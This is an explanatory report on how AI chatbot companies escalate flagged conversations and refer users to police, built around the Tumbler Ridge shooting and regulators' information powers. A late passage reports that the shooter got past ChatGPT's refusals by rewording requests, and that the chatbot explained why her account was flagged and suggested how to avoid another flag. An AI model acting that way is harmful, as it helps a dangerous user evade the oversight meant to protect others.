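# Government oversight of how AI companies escalate and report dangerous incidents

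## What happens when an AI company flags a dangerous conversation?

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use software to search conversations for signs that a user is breaking the company's rules or may hurt someone. Employees review some of the flagged conversations, and the company reports a small number of cases to the police. The companies wrote most of the rules for these decisions themselves. Governments began to ask about those rules after February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier but decided not to alert the police, its vice-president of global policy confirmed in a letter to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026).

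A flag is a signal, from software or a person, that a conversation may break the rules or point to danger. A company's internal escalation policy sets out who reviews flagged conversations and what they may do about them. A company makes a referral when it reports a user to the police without being asked, and the referral threshold is the test a case must meet before that happens.

### From a flag to a ban

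OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a process that starts with automated scanning. OpenAI scans what users write with classifiers (models that sort text into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies across the industry tend to scan in layers. Quick filters run while the chatbot is answering, slower and more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the filters caught, and periodic searches of stored logs look for what both missed.

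At this stage, software decides which conversations to flag, at a sensitivity set by employees, and it can miss dangerous ones. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT how much Tannerite, an explosive, he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. An OpenAI investigator looked for his chats only after the police had identified him, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. OpenAI then built an internal alert channel called AutoInvestigator, which notifies its investigators when a user seems to be moving towards something frightening. Such cases are difficult to detect because a single question about explosives or guns may be innocent, and only the sequence of questions looks like a plan.

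Software also flags people who pose no danger. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the newspaper that false positives include people writing fiction, people indulging a fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot handles them. A more sensitive setting catches more people like Livelsberger but also more harmless ones, and someone has to read all the flagged conversations. Sidhu and colleagues expect that burden to grow as the systems grow.

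A human reviewer makes the next decision. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the case as low risk, treat it as a violation, or escalate it for closer study. Reviewers may wrongly clear someone. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's tools had flagged her stalker's account over "mass casualty weapons". OpenAI reportedly suspended the man's access, then restored it after human review. By January 2026 he faced four felony counts, for bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her allegations are right, the reviewer overruled a correct flag.

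Most violations end with a ban, and OpenAI describes bans for violence as a matter between itself and the user. It closes the account, closes any others it can link to the same person, and tries to stop that person from opening new ones. Keeping a banned user out is hard. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the killings. A dangerous person also remains dangerous after losing access to ChatGPT, and the company can no longer see what that person is thinking about.

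Users can appeal bans, and the outcomes give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals between January and June 2026, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. That rate can't be applied to violence cases, because the figures cover bans for every reason, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The figures also don't show how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

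OpenAI has since added steps short of a ban. In a post on 30 October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, it has also notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

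### The decision to call the police

OpenAI can ban a user for breaking a rule, but it handles referrals to the police in a separate stage, which involves predicting what the user will do next. Investigators review a limited number of cases and score the risk against what the company calls structured criteria, which it has not published. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It describes this test as flexible because a user need not have specified a target, a means and a time. OpenAI loosened the criteria in this way after it had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, in the months before the case became public.

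Credibility is hard to judge from a conversation alone. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, told the New York Times that his team looks into where a user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he seems to have the means to act. Marple thinks the police should make this judgment instead of company employees. He is partly right, because the police can check for a criminal record or a previous complaint and a chatbot company usually cannot. But the police cannot assess conversations they have never seen, so the company has to make some first selection unless it forwards every flag.

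Marple also suspects that companies have a motive to stay silent, because a referral can oblige them to show how their own product answered a would-be attacker, and the answers may be embarrassing. OpenAI explains its restraint differently, saying that a police interrogation is distressing for someone who meant nothing by what they typed. Both reasons lead to fewer referrals, so an outsider who sees only the number of referrals cannot tell which one influenced a company.

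Some cases are easy because the user states the target, place and time. A 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month and described waiting for her in the car park of her gym. Police arrested him after a report from OpenAI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

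In April 2026 a French police tactical unit in Strasbourg arrested a 37-year-old man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions. The man had a psychiatric history, and doctors hospitalised him against his will when his custody ended. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* credits the FBI with detecting the exchange, so OpenAI's part in it is uncertain. The alert was a false alarm as a criminal matter, but given the hospitalisation, it is less clear whether it was a mistake.

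Companies can also contact people other than the police. In 2025, when OpenAI first drew public attention for reporting users, it said that it did not refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy, and that ChatGPT directed them to helplines (The Mainstream, *OpenAI Confirms ChatGPT Messages Could Be Sent To Police*, 2025). OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked. In April 2026, it promised a similar arrangement for adults, who would name a trusted contact in advance.

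A company that decides to make a referral must also choose what to send and to whom. In June 2026, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old man on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to stop paying child support. OpenAI had passed his records to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the information reached the state police from there, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Such an omission would matter because the replies could show whether the man was pursuing a plan or following the chatbot's lead, and because they might reflect badly on OpenAI.

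Anthropic once told police that a user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights", but it provided no transcripts, according to Common Dreams. Officers therefore had to rely on the company's interpretation of the threat. They made no arrests, and the user later said he had been joking.

### Two kinds of report

Referrals differ from incident reports, though public debate often confuses the two. In a referral, a company tells the police about a person, whom officers can then visit. It is useful only before the harm happens. A company files an incident report to tell a regulator about a failure of its own AI system or harm from it. The regulator can demand changes to the product, and the report usually comes after something has gone wrong.

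Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he intends to shoot his colleagues. The chatbot refuses to help and gives him a crisis line number, a classifier flags the exchange, and a reviewer bans him the same afternoon, all as intended. Under California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most capable models, the company has nothing to report, because a user's violent plan is not one of the law's four triggers. Those concern matters such as stolen model weights and loss of control over a model. The company can file every incident report the law requires, on time, and still have no rule about when to call the police. Conversely, if thieves copy a model's weights and somebody dies as a result, the developer must report it to California, but there may be no user to refer to the police.

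A dangerous conversation can become a reportable incident after an attack. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incidents include those in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, which might cover a chatbot that helped a killer prepare. But the company would report the incident after the attack, when a referral would be too late to prevent it.

Referrals are also easily confused with police requests for data, in which the police ask first. Under its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant before it gives American police the content of a conversation, unless someone's life or physical safety is in immediate danger. It also normally notifies the user beforehand. A company makes a referral without a police request or a judge's approval, and OpenAI's April account of referrals contains no promise to tell the user.

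### What the companies publish

OpenAI has stated its threshold, but Anthropic's published terms are looser. Its privacy policy, revised in 2026, lets it share conversations with the police when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to, among other things, "prevent serious harm to a person or property". An older version already permitted disclosure to protect anyone's health and safety, and Anthropic still requires valid legal process when a government requests disclosure, except in an emergency that may bring imminent physical harm or death. *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, a critical essay on LessWrong, therefore overstates the change when it presents good faith as replacing a warrant.

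Users can learn from this kind of clause when Anthropic may disclose their words. The clause doesn't commit the company to a referral in any particular case, and readers can't use it to predict one. Meta's privacy policy has a similar clause. As quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, it says Meta may share information with the police where reasonably necessary to address illegal activity, protect people or prevent death.

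OpenAI is also more explicit about who reads flagged conversations. Anthropic's transparency page says that a Safeguards Team designs the detection systems and enforces the rules, but it doesn't describe how a person reviews a threat of violence. The page also gives no count of referrals over violence, though it does say that Anthropic sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material. Federal law requires those reports, and they are easy to count because companies have to file them on a standard form.

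OpenAI published the first figure for violence-related referrals on 30 October 2026, reporting "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, or a little more than two a day. It said the referrals had helped disrupt violent plots. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the New York Times reported on the subject early in the year, which would mean roughly one referral that quarter for every four million users.

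The figure is hard to interpret further. As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or state how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge. It gave no total for an earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria have produced more referrals. It also did not explain what counts as one referral. In its child-safety reporting, OpenAI warns that several reports may concern the same user, and the 200 could include similar repeats.

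The most serious gap is the number of cases that investigators studied and chose not to refer. Two hundred referrals from 250 investigations would mean that employees refer 80% of the cases they investigate to the police, while 200 from 20,000 would mean that they refer 1%. They chose not to refer the Tumbler Ridge account. As evidence that referrals work, OpenAI linked to news reports of the Brazilian arrest and a cyberstalking case in Florida. The company picked both examples, and the Brazilian suspect denies the accusation.

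OpenAI has promised more information in a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that. The first edition will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and what the company calls relevant data. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans, or any other specific count.

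## What did OpenAI know before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and what did Canada learn by asking?

One of the cases that OpenAI reviewed and chose not to refer became public on 20 February 2026, ten days after the user killed eight people. Canadian ministers asked the company to explain its decision. Within a week, OpenAI described its old referral threshold, said it had already loosened it, and promised further changes. It did not share the conversations, and most of what the public knows about them comes from a journalist.

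### The decision in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town about 1,180 kilometres north of Vancouver. *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the Wall Street Journal article that revealed the case, reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's vice-president O'Leary later told the Canadian government that human reviewers examined the flagged account, and that OpenAI then banned it but made no referral.

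Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has said it considered alerting the Canadian authorities. The details of the internal debate are less certain because they come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. They said that about a dozen employees discussed the case, and that some saw the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the police, but the leaders decided against it. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI later confirmed this sequence of events.

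News reports differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026) attributes it to the dozen employees. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and management refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). This allegation is stronger than the Wall Street Journal's account, in which "some employees" may have been a minority of the team. If British Columbia is right, the reviewers did their job and management overruled them, so a better-worded threshold might have made no difference, whereas the threshold looks more like the cause if the group itself decided. O'Leary's letter mentions no disagreement and doesn't identify who made the decision.

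OpenAI's motive for not alerting police is also in dispute. Victims' families allege in their lawsuits that executives put the company's image ahead of safety (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). No court has ruled on this claim. OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal its usual reasons for restraint, which are protecting users' privacy and avoiding the distress of an unnecessary police visit.

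One of those lawsuits also alleges that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may be the name of a category that the software searches for. If so, the flag would mean that the conversations resembled planning, and reviewers then had to judge whether they really were planning. The flag could therefore be consistent with OpenAI's defence that it found no planning of the kind its threshold required.

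O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". Several news reports changed the "and" to "or", which would mean that OpenAI found neither quality. The original wording is weaker. It means only that OpenAI did not find both together, so reviewers may have thought the danger was real but not close, for example if they saw a believable plan with no date.

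OpenAI also lacked information that others had. The Wall Street Journal reported that the police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. She had built a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting, and had posted pictures of herself at a gun range. It is unclear how much of this existed by June 2025 or whether OpenAI's reviewers looked for any of it. The police had not seen the conversations. A referral would have given them the chats to consider alongside their own history with her, though this doesn't show that it would have prevented the attack.

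After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened her second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it.

### From the attack to the press report

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

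OpenAI happened to be meeting with the British Columbia government that week. Premier David Eby gave reporters a timeline, which the radio station CJME published. Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, met the company at around 1:30 p.m. on 10 February to discuss regulation, shortly before police announced an active shooter. Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met OpenAI representatives on 11 February, a couple of hours after police had named the attacker. On 12 February, OpenAI asked Sali how to contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the killings.

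The province passed the request to its director of policing, who put OpenAI in touch with the RCMP. OpenAI did not tell any member of the government that it might have evidence about the shootings, according to a provincial statement in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). Eby said the time frame made him angry. OpenAI, however, said it had "proactively reached out" to the RCMP, according to GMA News' *Canada summons OpenAI over failure to report mass shooter*.

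These accounts are compatible. OpenAI approached the police without waiting for a demand, after police had published the attacker's name. Eby's timeline doesn't show whether the employees at the 11 February meeting knew about the banned account. They had come to talk about opening a Canadian office, and the people who review flagged conversations may not yet have told them.

The public learned of the ban on 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal published its article and OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the account without telling the police. The next day, Eby said in a B.C. government statement (2026) that police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by AI and social media companies. He later promised that the public would learn "what decisions were made and why", through a coroner's inquest or a public inquiry if necessary.

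### The summons to Ottawa

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, contacted OpenAI over the weekend after the article appeared. On Monday 23 February he announced that he had "summoned" the company's senior safety team to Ottawa for the next day. He wanted to know why OpenAI had not gone to the police, how its safety protocols worked, and what its "escalation thresholds" were, according to National Post's *Minister to meet with OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

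The summons was a request rather than a legal order, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. OpenAI had no Canadian office at the time, and Canada's privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies without one are difficult to investigate. Canadian privacy law also did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Solomon could still threaten to change the law, and he told reporters that all options were on the table.

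Solomon and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture met OpenAI's safety team on the evening of 24 February and came out "disappointed". BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Solomon said the company had presented no "concrete changes", and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless it changed its approach quickly. The next morning, Solomon said there was "of course a failure" but declined to discuss the details of the case (Taylor, 2026, *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*). The ministers may therefore have learned more about June 2025 than they told the public.

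O’Leary sent her letter two days after the meeting. It confirmed the flag, the human review and the ban, disclosed the second account, and made four promises:

- OpenAI would keep revising its referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts, including on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".
- It would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct users in distress to helplines and other support in their own region.
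- OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems are to violence.

The police contacts fix an obvious problem, since two weeks earlier OpenAI had been asking a premier's aide how to reach the RCMP. Outsiders would struggle to check the other promises because O'Leary set no deadlines or measures for them. Despite promising transparency, OpenAI has so far released little information specific to Canada. Its October figure, for example, doesn't show how many referrals reached the RCMP.

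Eby called the commitments "cold comfort for the people of Tumbler Ridge". He argued that companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds when they faced no apparent consequences for failing to follow them, and he asked Ottawa for a national minimum. His objection applies even to a well-designed policy, because a company that has voluntarily lowered its threshold can raise it again without telling anyone. Solomon preferred to let OpenAI report on its progress before he and his colleagues turned to legislation.

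### The old threshold and the new one

O’Leary described both versions of the threshold, though she quoted neither in full.

| Criterion | In June 2025 | Under the revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | "Credible and imminent planning" | "An imminent and credible risk" |
| Target, means and timing | Not stated, though the revision implies that their absence counted against a referral | The user need not have discussed them if there may still be a "potential risk of imminent violence" |
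| Who assesses the case | Human reviewers | Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases |
| Result for the attacker's first account | Ban, no referral | Referral, according to OpenAI |

Both versions contain the words "credible" and "imminent", but the new one replaces "planning" with "risk". This looks like a significant loosening, because a person can be dangerous without having planned anything. But the company may have been using the two words interchangeably, since an OpenAI spokeswoman had already described the old test to the Wall Street Journal as "credible and imminent risk".

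The clearer change is that a user no longer has to mention a target, means or timing, but O'Leary did not explain what evidence reviewers should rely on instead. Possible signs include repeated violent fantasies, admiration for earlier attackers or a sudden change in tone, but many people who show any one of these will never hurt anyone. Two reviewers following her description could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same account.

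O'Leary wrote that under the revised policy, OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. This may well be true, given that some employees reportedly wanted to refer it under the stricter test. But her statement is weak evidence that the new policy works, because everyone at OpenAI now knows what this user went on to do. OpenAI could better evaluate the policy by giving reviewers a mixture of old flagged cases without telling them the outcomes, then counting how many harmless users they would refer to the police under the new criteria for each dangerous one.

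The timing of the policy change also matters. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", and Global News reported that the company would not give an exact date despite repeated requests. If the looser criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI could have reviewed its records of old bans, found that this account met the criteria, and referred it to police before the attack. It apparently applied the new criteria only to new flags.

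Solomon asked for such a review in early March, when he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he wanted the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon said Altman agreed to apply the new standards to previously flagged cases (Global News, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting*). This was arguably the most valuable concession the ministers won, because someone OpenAI banned in 2025 might still be planning an attack in 2026. But OpenAI carries out the review itself, so the public relies on the company to disclose how many cases it reopened and what it did about them.

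### The apology

Altman also promised Eby and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, that he would apologise to the town. About a month later, on 24 April, the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published his letter. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," Altman wrote, referring to the account OpenAI had banned in June.

He went further than O'Leary, who had described the decision in February without expressing regret. But he did not explain why OpenAI had made that decision or say whether anyone had misapplied the policy. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter, Fortune reported. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW (2026).

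### The fight over the conversations

BetaKit reported that when O'Leary wrote her letter, OpenAI had not shown the conversations, including ChatGPT's replies, to the public or the Canadian government. The RCMP had received at least some information about the attacker's use of ChatGPT, including the second account. But police evidence in an open investigation does not automatically reach ministers, and British Columbia asked OpenAI for the chat history.

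OpenAI refused, according to Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general. She disclosed the refusal on 21 September 2026, when she announced the province's lawsuit, and said that "we should all be asking them why". OpenAI replied with a short statement that expressed sympathy and promised to cooperate with governments and the police. The statement, as Weichel quotes it, did not address the refusal.

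There is a reasonable case for such a refusal. OpenAI normally asks American police for a warrant, and users would have little privacy if it gave politicians the same conversations on request. A government with a legitimate need can go to court. That argument is weaker here because the user is dead and the conversations are relevant to eight killings, but a company might still want a judge to make the exception.

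Three days after Sharma spoke, Mother Jones published a report by Mark Follman, its national affairs editor. Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. He told CTV News that the two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but Van Rootselaar got around the refusals by repeating or rewording her requests.

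Follman also reported that the shooter used her second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why her content had been flagged and suggested a way to avoid another flag. If this is accurate, the case involves a product failure as well as a decision about a user. In February, the ministers had mainly asked why OpenAI had not called the police. They could not have asked why ChatGPT had helped a banned user evade OpenAI's safeguards unless the company had told them about it.

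These claims rest on Follman's reading of the logs and on unnamed sources. OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account. O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company discovered the account's connection to the attacker after the attacker's name became public, but software could have flagged the account's conversations earlier without anyone linking them to the banned user. Either OpenAI's detection failed to flag the account, or it did flag it and someone may have looked at the attacker's conversations a second time and again decided not to call the police.

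A court has now ordered the release of the logs, which the families and the province had been unable to obtain for the public by asking. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ruled in the lawsuits against OpenAI that the conversations should become public on 8 December. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had given three reasons for keeping them sealed, and the judge rejected each of them:

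- **British Columbia's privacy law.** Corley called the company's reference to it "vague" and noted that no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month.
- **The RCMP investigation.** The RCMP had not asked the court to seal anything.
- **The US Stored Communications Act**, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

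The judge did allow some redactions, mostly of advice about making explosives and other weapons. OpenAI gave these three reasons for sealing court records, so they may not be the reasons it turned down the province.

### The limits of a voluntary request

OpenAI was much more willing to talk about its future conduct than about June 2025. The ministers obtained new commitments within days of the meeting and a review of old cases soon afterwards, but no public account of who made the decision, what the dissenting employees argued, or when the criteria changed. Promises carried little legal risk for the company, whereas a detailed account of the debate could have helped the families who later sued it. OpenAI could decline to answer questions without penalty.

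The request also concerned only OpenAI. In late February, Solomon said the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their escalation policies but intended to. OpenAI had to explain itself because eight people were dead and a newspaper had found sources inside the company. A rival that had made the same decision about a user who never attacked anyone would not have had to explain it.

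Privacy may justify OpenAI's reluctance to hand over a user's conversations, but not its secrecy about the referral criteria, which contain no information about any user. OpenAI could argue that publishing the criteria would teach dangerous people what to avoid typing, but that would be a reason to show them to a regulator in confidence. Canada had no regulator responsible for requesting them.

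## Which legal powers can force a company to explain its policy?

Canada's ministers could only ask OpenAI to explain itself, but other public bodies can issue an information order, a legally binding demand that a company answer questions or hand over documents. American and Australian regulators sent such orders to chatbot companies in autumn 2025, before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Ten weeks after the shooting, prosecutors in Florida announced subpoenas for OpenAI's rules on violent users. Privacy commissioners, the British communications regulator Ofcom and parliamentary committees can also compel answers, although the main examples concern other subjects.

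### Studies of several companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, but not to Anthropic, mainly to learn how chatbots affect children.

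The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* has 23 items. Companies had 45 days to respond, and an official at each company had to swear to the answers. The order concerns "AI companions", but it defines them as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, which is broad enough to include ChatGPT. Three items bear on escalation:

- Item 13 covers how a company looks for harm after it releases a product, for example through classifiers or human review, and the qualifications of the people who do this work.
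- Item 15 covers each message that broke the company's rules, with its date, the user's age group and any action the company took.
- Item 17 covers the number of complaints about the chatbot's answers that the company escalated each month. It also covers all documents about employees' concerns over harm, including internal chat messages.

The FTC issued the order about three months after OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account. The order defines a user as someone in the United States, so OpenAI did not have to list a Canadian's messages under Item 15, which might otherwise have covered the ban. Item 17 is not clearly limited to US users, and it may have covered the discussion in which employees reportedly urged a referral, depending on how OpenAI interpreted "negative impact" in the order. The FTC did not directly ask in any of the 23 items when a company calls the police.

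Companies can also negotiate over what they provide. The order encourages them to propose narrower searches, and a literal answer to item 15 could be enormous, because a company like Anthropic bans millions of accounts in six months. If they can't agree, a company can petition the FTC to limit or cancel the order, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Court enforcement is the main threat, because the FTC Act's daily fine for failing to file a required report is below $1,000 even after adjusting for inflation.

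These studies usually end in a public staff report. The FTC (2025) published its report on an earlier study, of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, about a year after sending the orders. It does not appear to have published anything from the chatbot study by early December 2026, almost fifteen months after that study began.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. It could have more serious consequences for the companies than a 6(b) study. According to DLA Piper, the FTC doesn't use answers from a 6(b) study for law enforcement, although they can influence which cases it brings later.

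On 16 October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent notices requiring four providers of companion chatbots (Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi) to explain how they had protected children between July and September of that year. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* gives the legal basis as section 56(2) of the Online Safety Act 2021. According to eSafety, a provider that fails to comply could face a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day.

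The regulator published a summary of the answers in March 2026. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that only Character.AI directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, including 16 moderators. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5. Chub AI had nobody dedicated to this work, and neither did Nomi, which had seven employees in total.

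eSafety also obtained figures that outsiders can compare, because it had asked every provider about the same three months. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. The differences may reflect the number of users or how easy it was to file a report, so they don't show which chatbot was the most dangerous.

The notices led to changes. eSafety reports that Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians and removed open-ended chat for under-18s, and that Chai restricted chatting to paying subscribers. Chub AI blocked Australian users. eSafety lists this among the developments that followed its notices, but it also found that the block began on 1 October, two weeks before it issued the notices. Chub AI may have been responding to earlier contact with the regulator or to Australia's new rules on harmful content.

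These notices concerned sexual material and self-harm. eSafety asked whether providers reported child abuse material to the authorities, but its published findings don't cover what providers did about users who threatened other people. eSafety could probably ask about that too, since a notice can cover any of the government's safety expectations.

### Investigations of one company

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has come closest to demanding an escalation policy. On 21 April 2026, he announced a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI was responsible for a fatal shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT, according to court records cited in News4JAX's *Florida attorney general targets OpenAI over ChatGPT’s role in FSU campus shooting* (2026). He had asked when the campus was busiest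 and, hours before the attack, how the country might react to a shooting there.

Florida prosecutors subpoenaed all of OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten others or themselves, and on reporting possible crimes to the police (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). They requested materials from March 2024 to April 2026, including the date of every change. The subpoena therefore covered both the criteria that OpenAI used on the Tumbler Ridge account and the looser ones that replaced them. If OpenAI complied, the prosecutors know exactly when the threshold changed, which the company would not tell Canadian reporters.

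Prosecutors also asked for organisation charts from three dates, the last of which was the day of the Florida shooting. The charts could help them identify who was responsible for the policy. But the published list of requests doesn't include records of whether OpenAI's software had flagged Ikner's account or whether anyone had reviewed it. OpenAI says that after the attack it identified the account and told the police about it. Prosecutors may have asked about earlier flags separately, because without that information they would know the rules but not whether OpenAI had a chance to apply them.

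The announcement gives no deadline or penalty, though courts can generally hold someone who ignores a subpoena in contempt. Uthmeier said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", but acknowledged he was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the attack and said it was cooperating.

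Florida then sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, alleging that they had concealed serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, the state asked for an injunction to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). Florida does not appear to have published the policies it demanded. They may become public if the state uses them as evidence, but prosecutors have no duty to publish a general account of how OpenAI handles threats.

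Canada's privacy commissioner can also summon witnesses and compel documents under section 12.1 of PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law. Obstructing an investigation is an offence punishable by a fine of up to C$100,000. The commissioner began investigating OpenAI in April 2023 after a complaint, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta later joined. The four regulators announced their findings on 6 May 2026, three months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But the investigation concerned the personal information OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the Ontario Bar Association, and did not address reporting to the police.

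The case still shows what this power can achieve. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) is an official public account of the investigation, and OpenAI agreed to file quarterly reports until it has met its commitments (Bronskill and Karadeglija, *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*, 2026). But the investigation took three years, and OpenAI had retired the models in question by the time it ended (CKOM). An escalation policy could change several times in that period.

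Privacy law is also better suited to questions about referring too many users to the police than too few. Someone whose conversations OpenAI wrongly sent to the police could complain that the company disclosed personal information without good reason, but the family of someone killed by a user OpenAI did not refer has no obvious privacy complaint.

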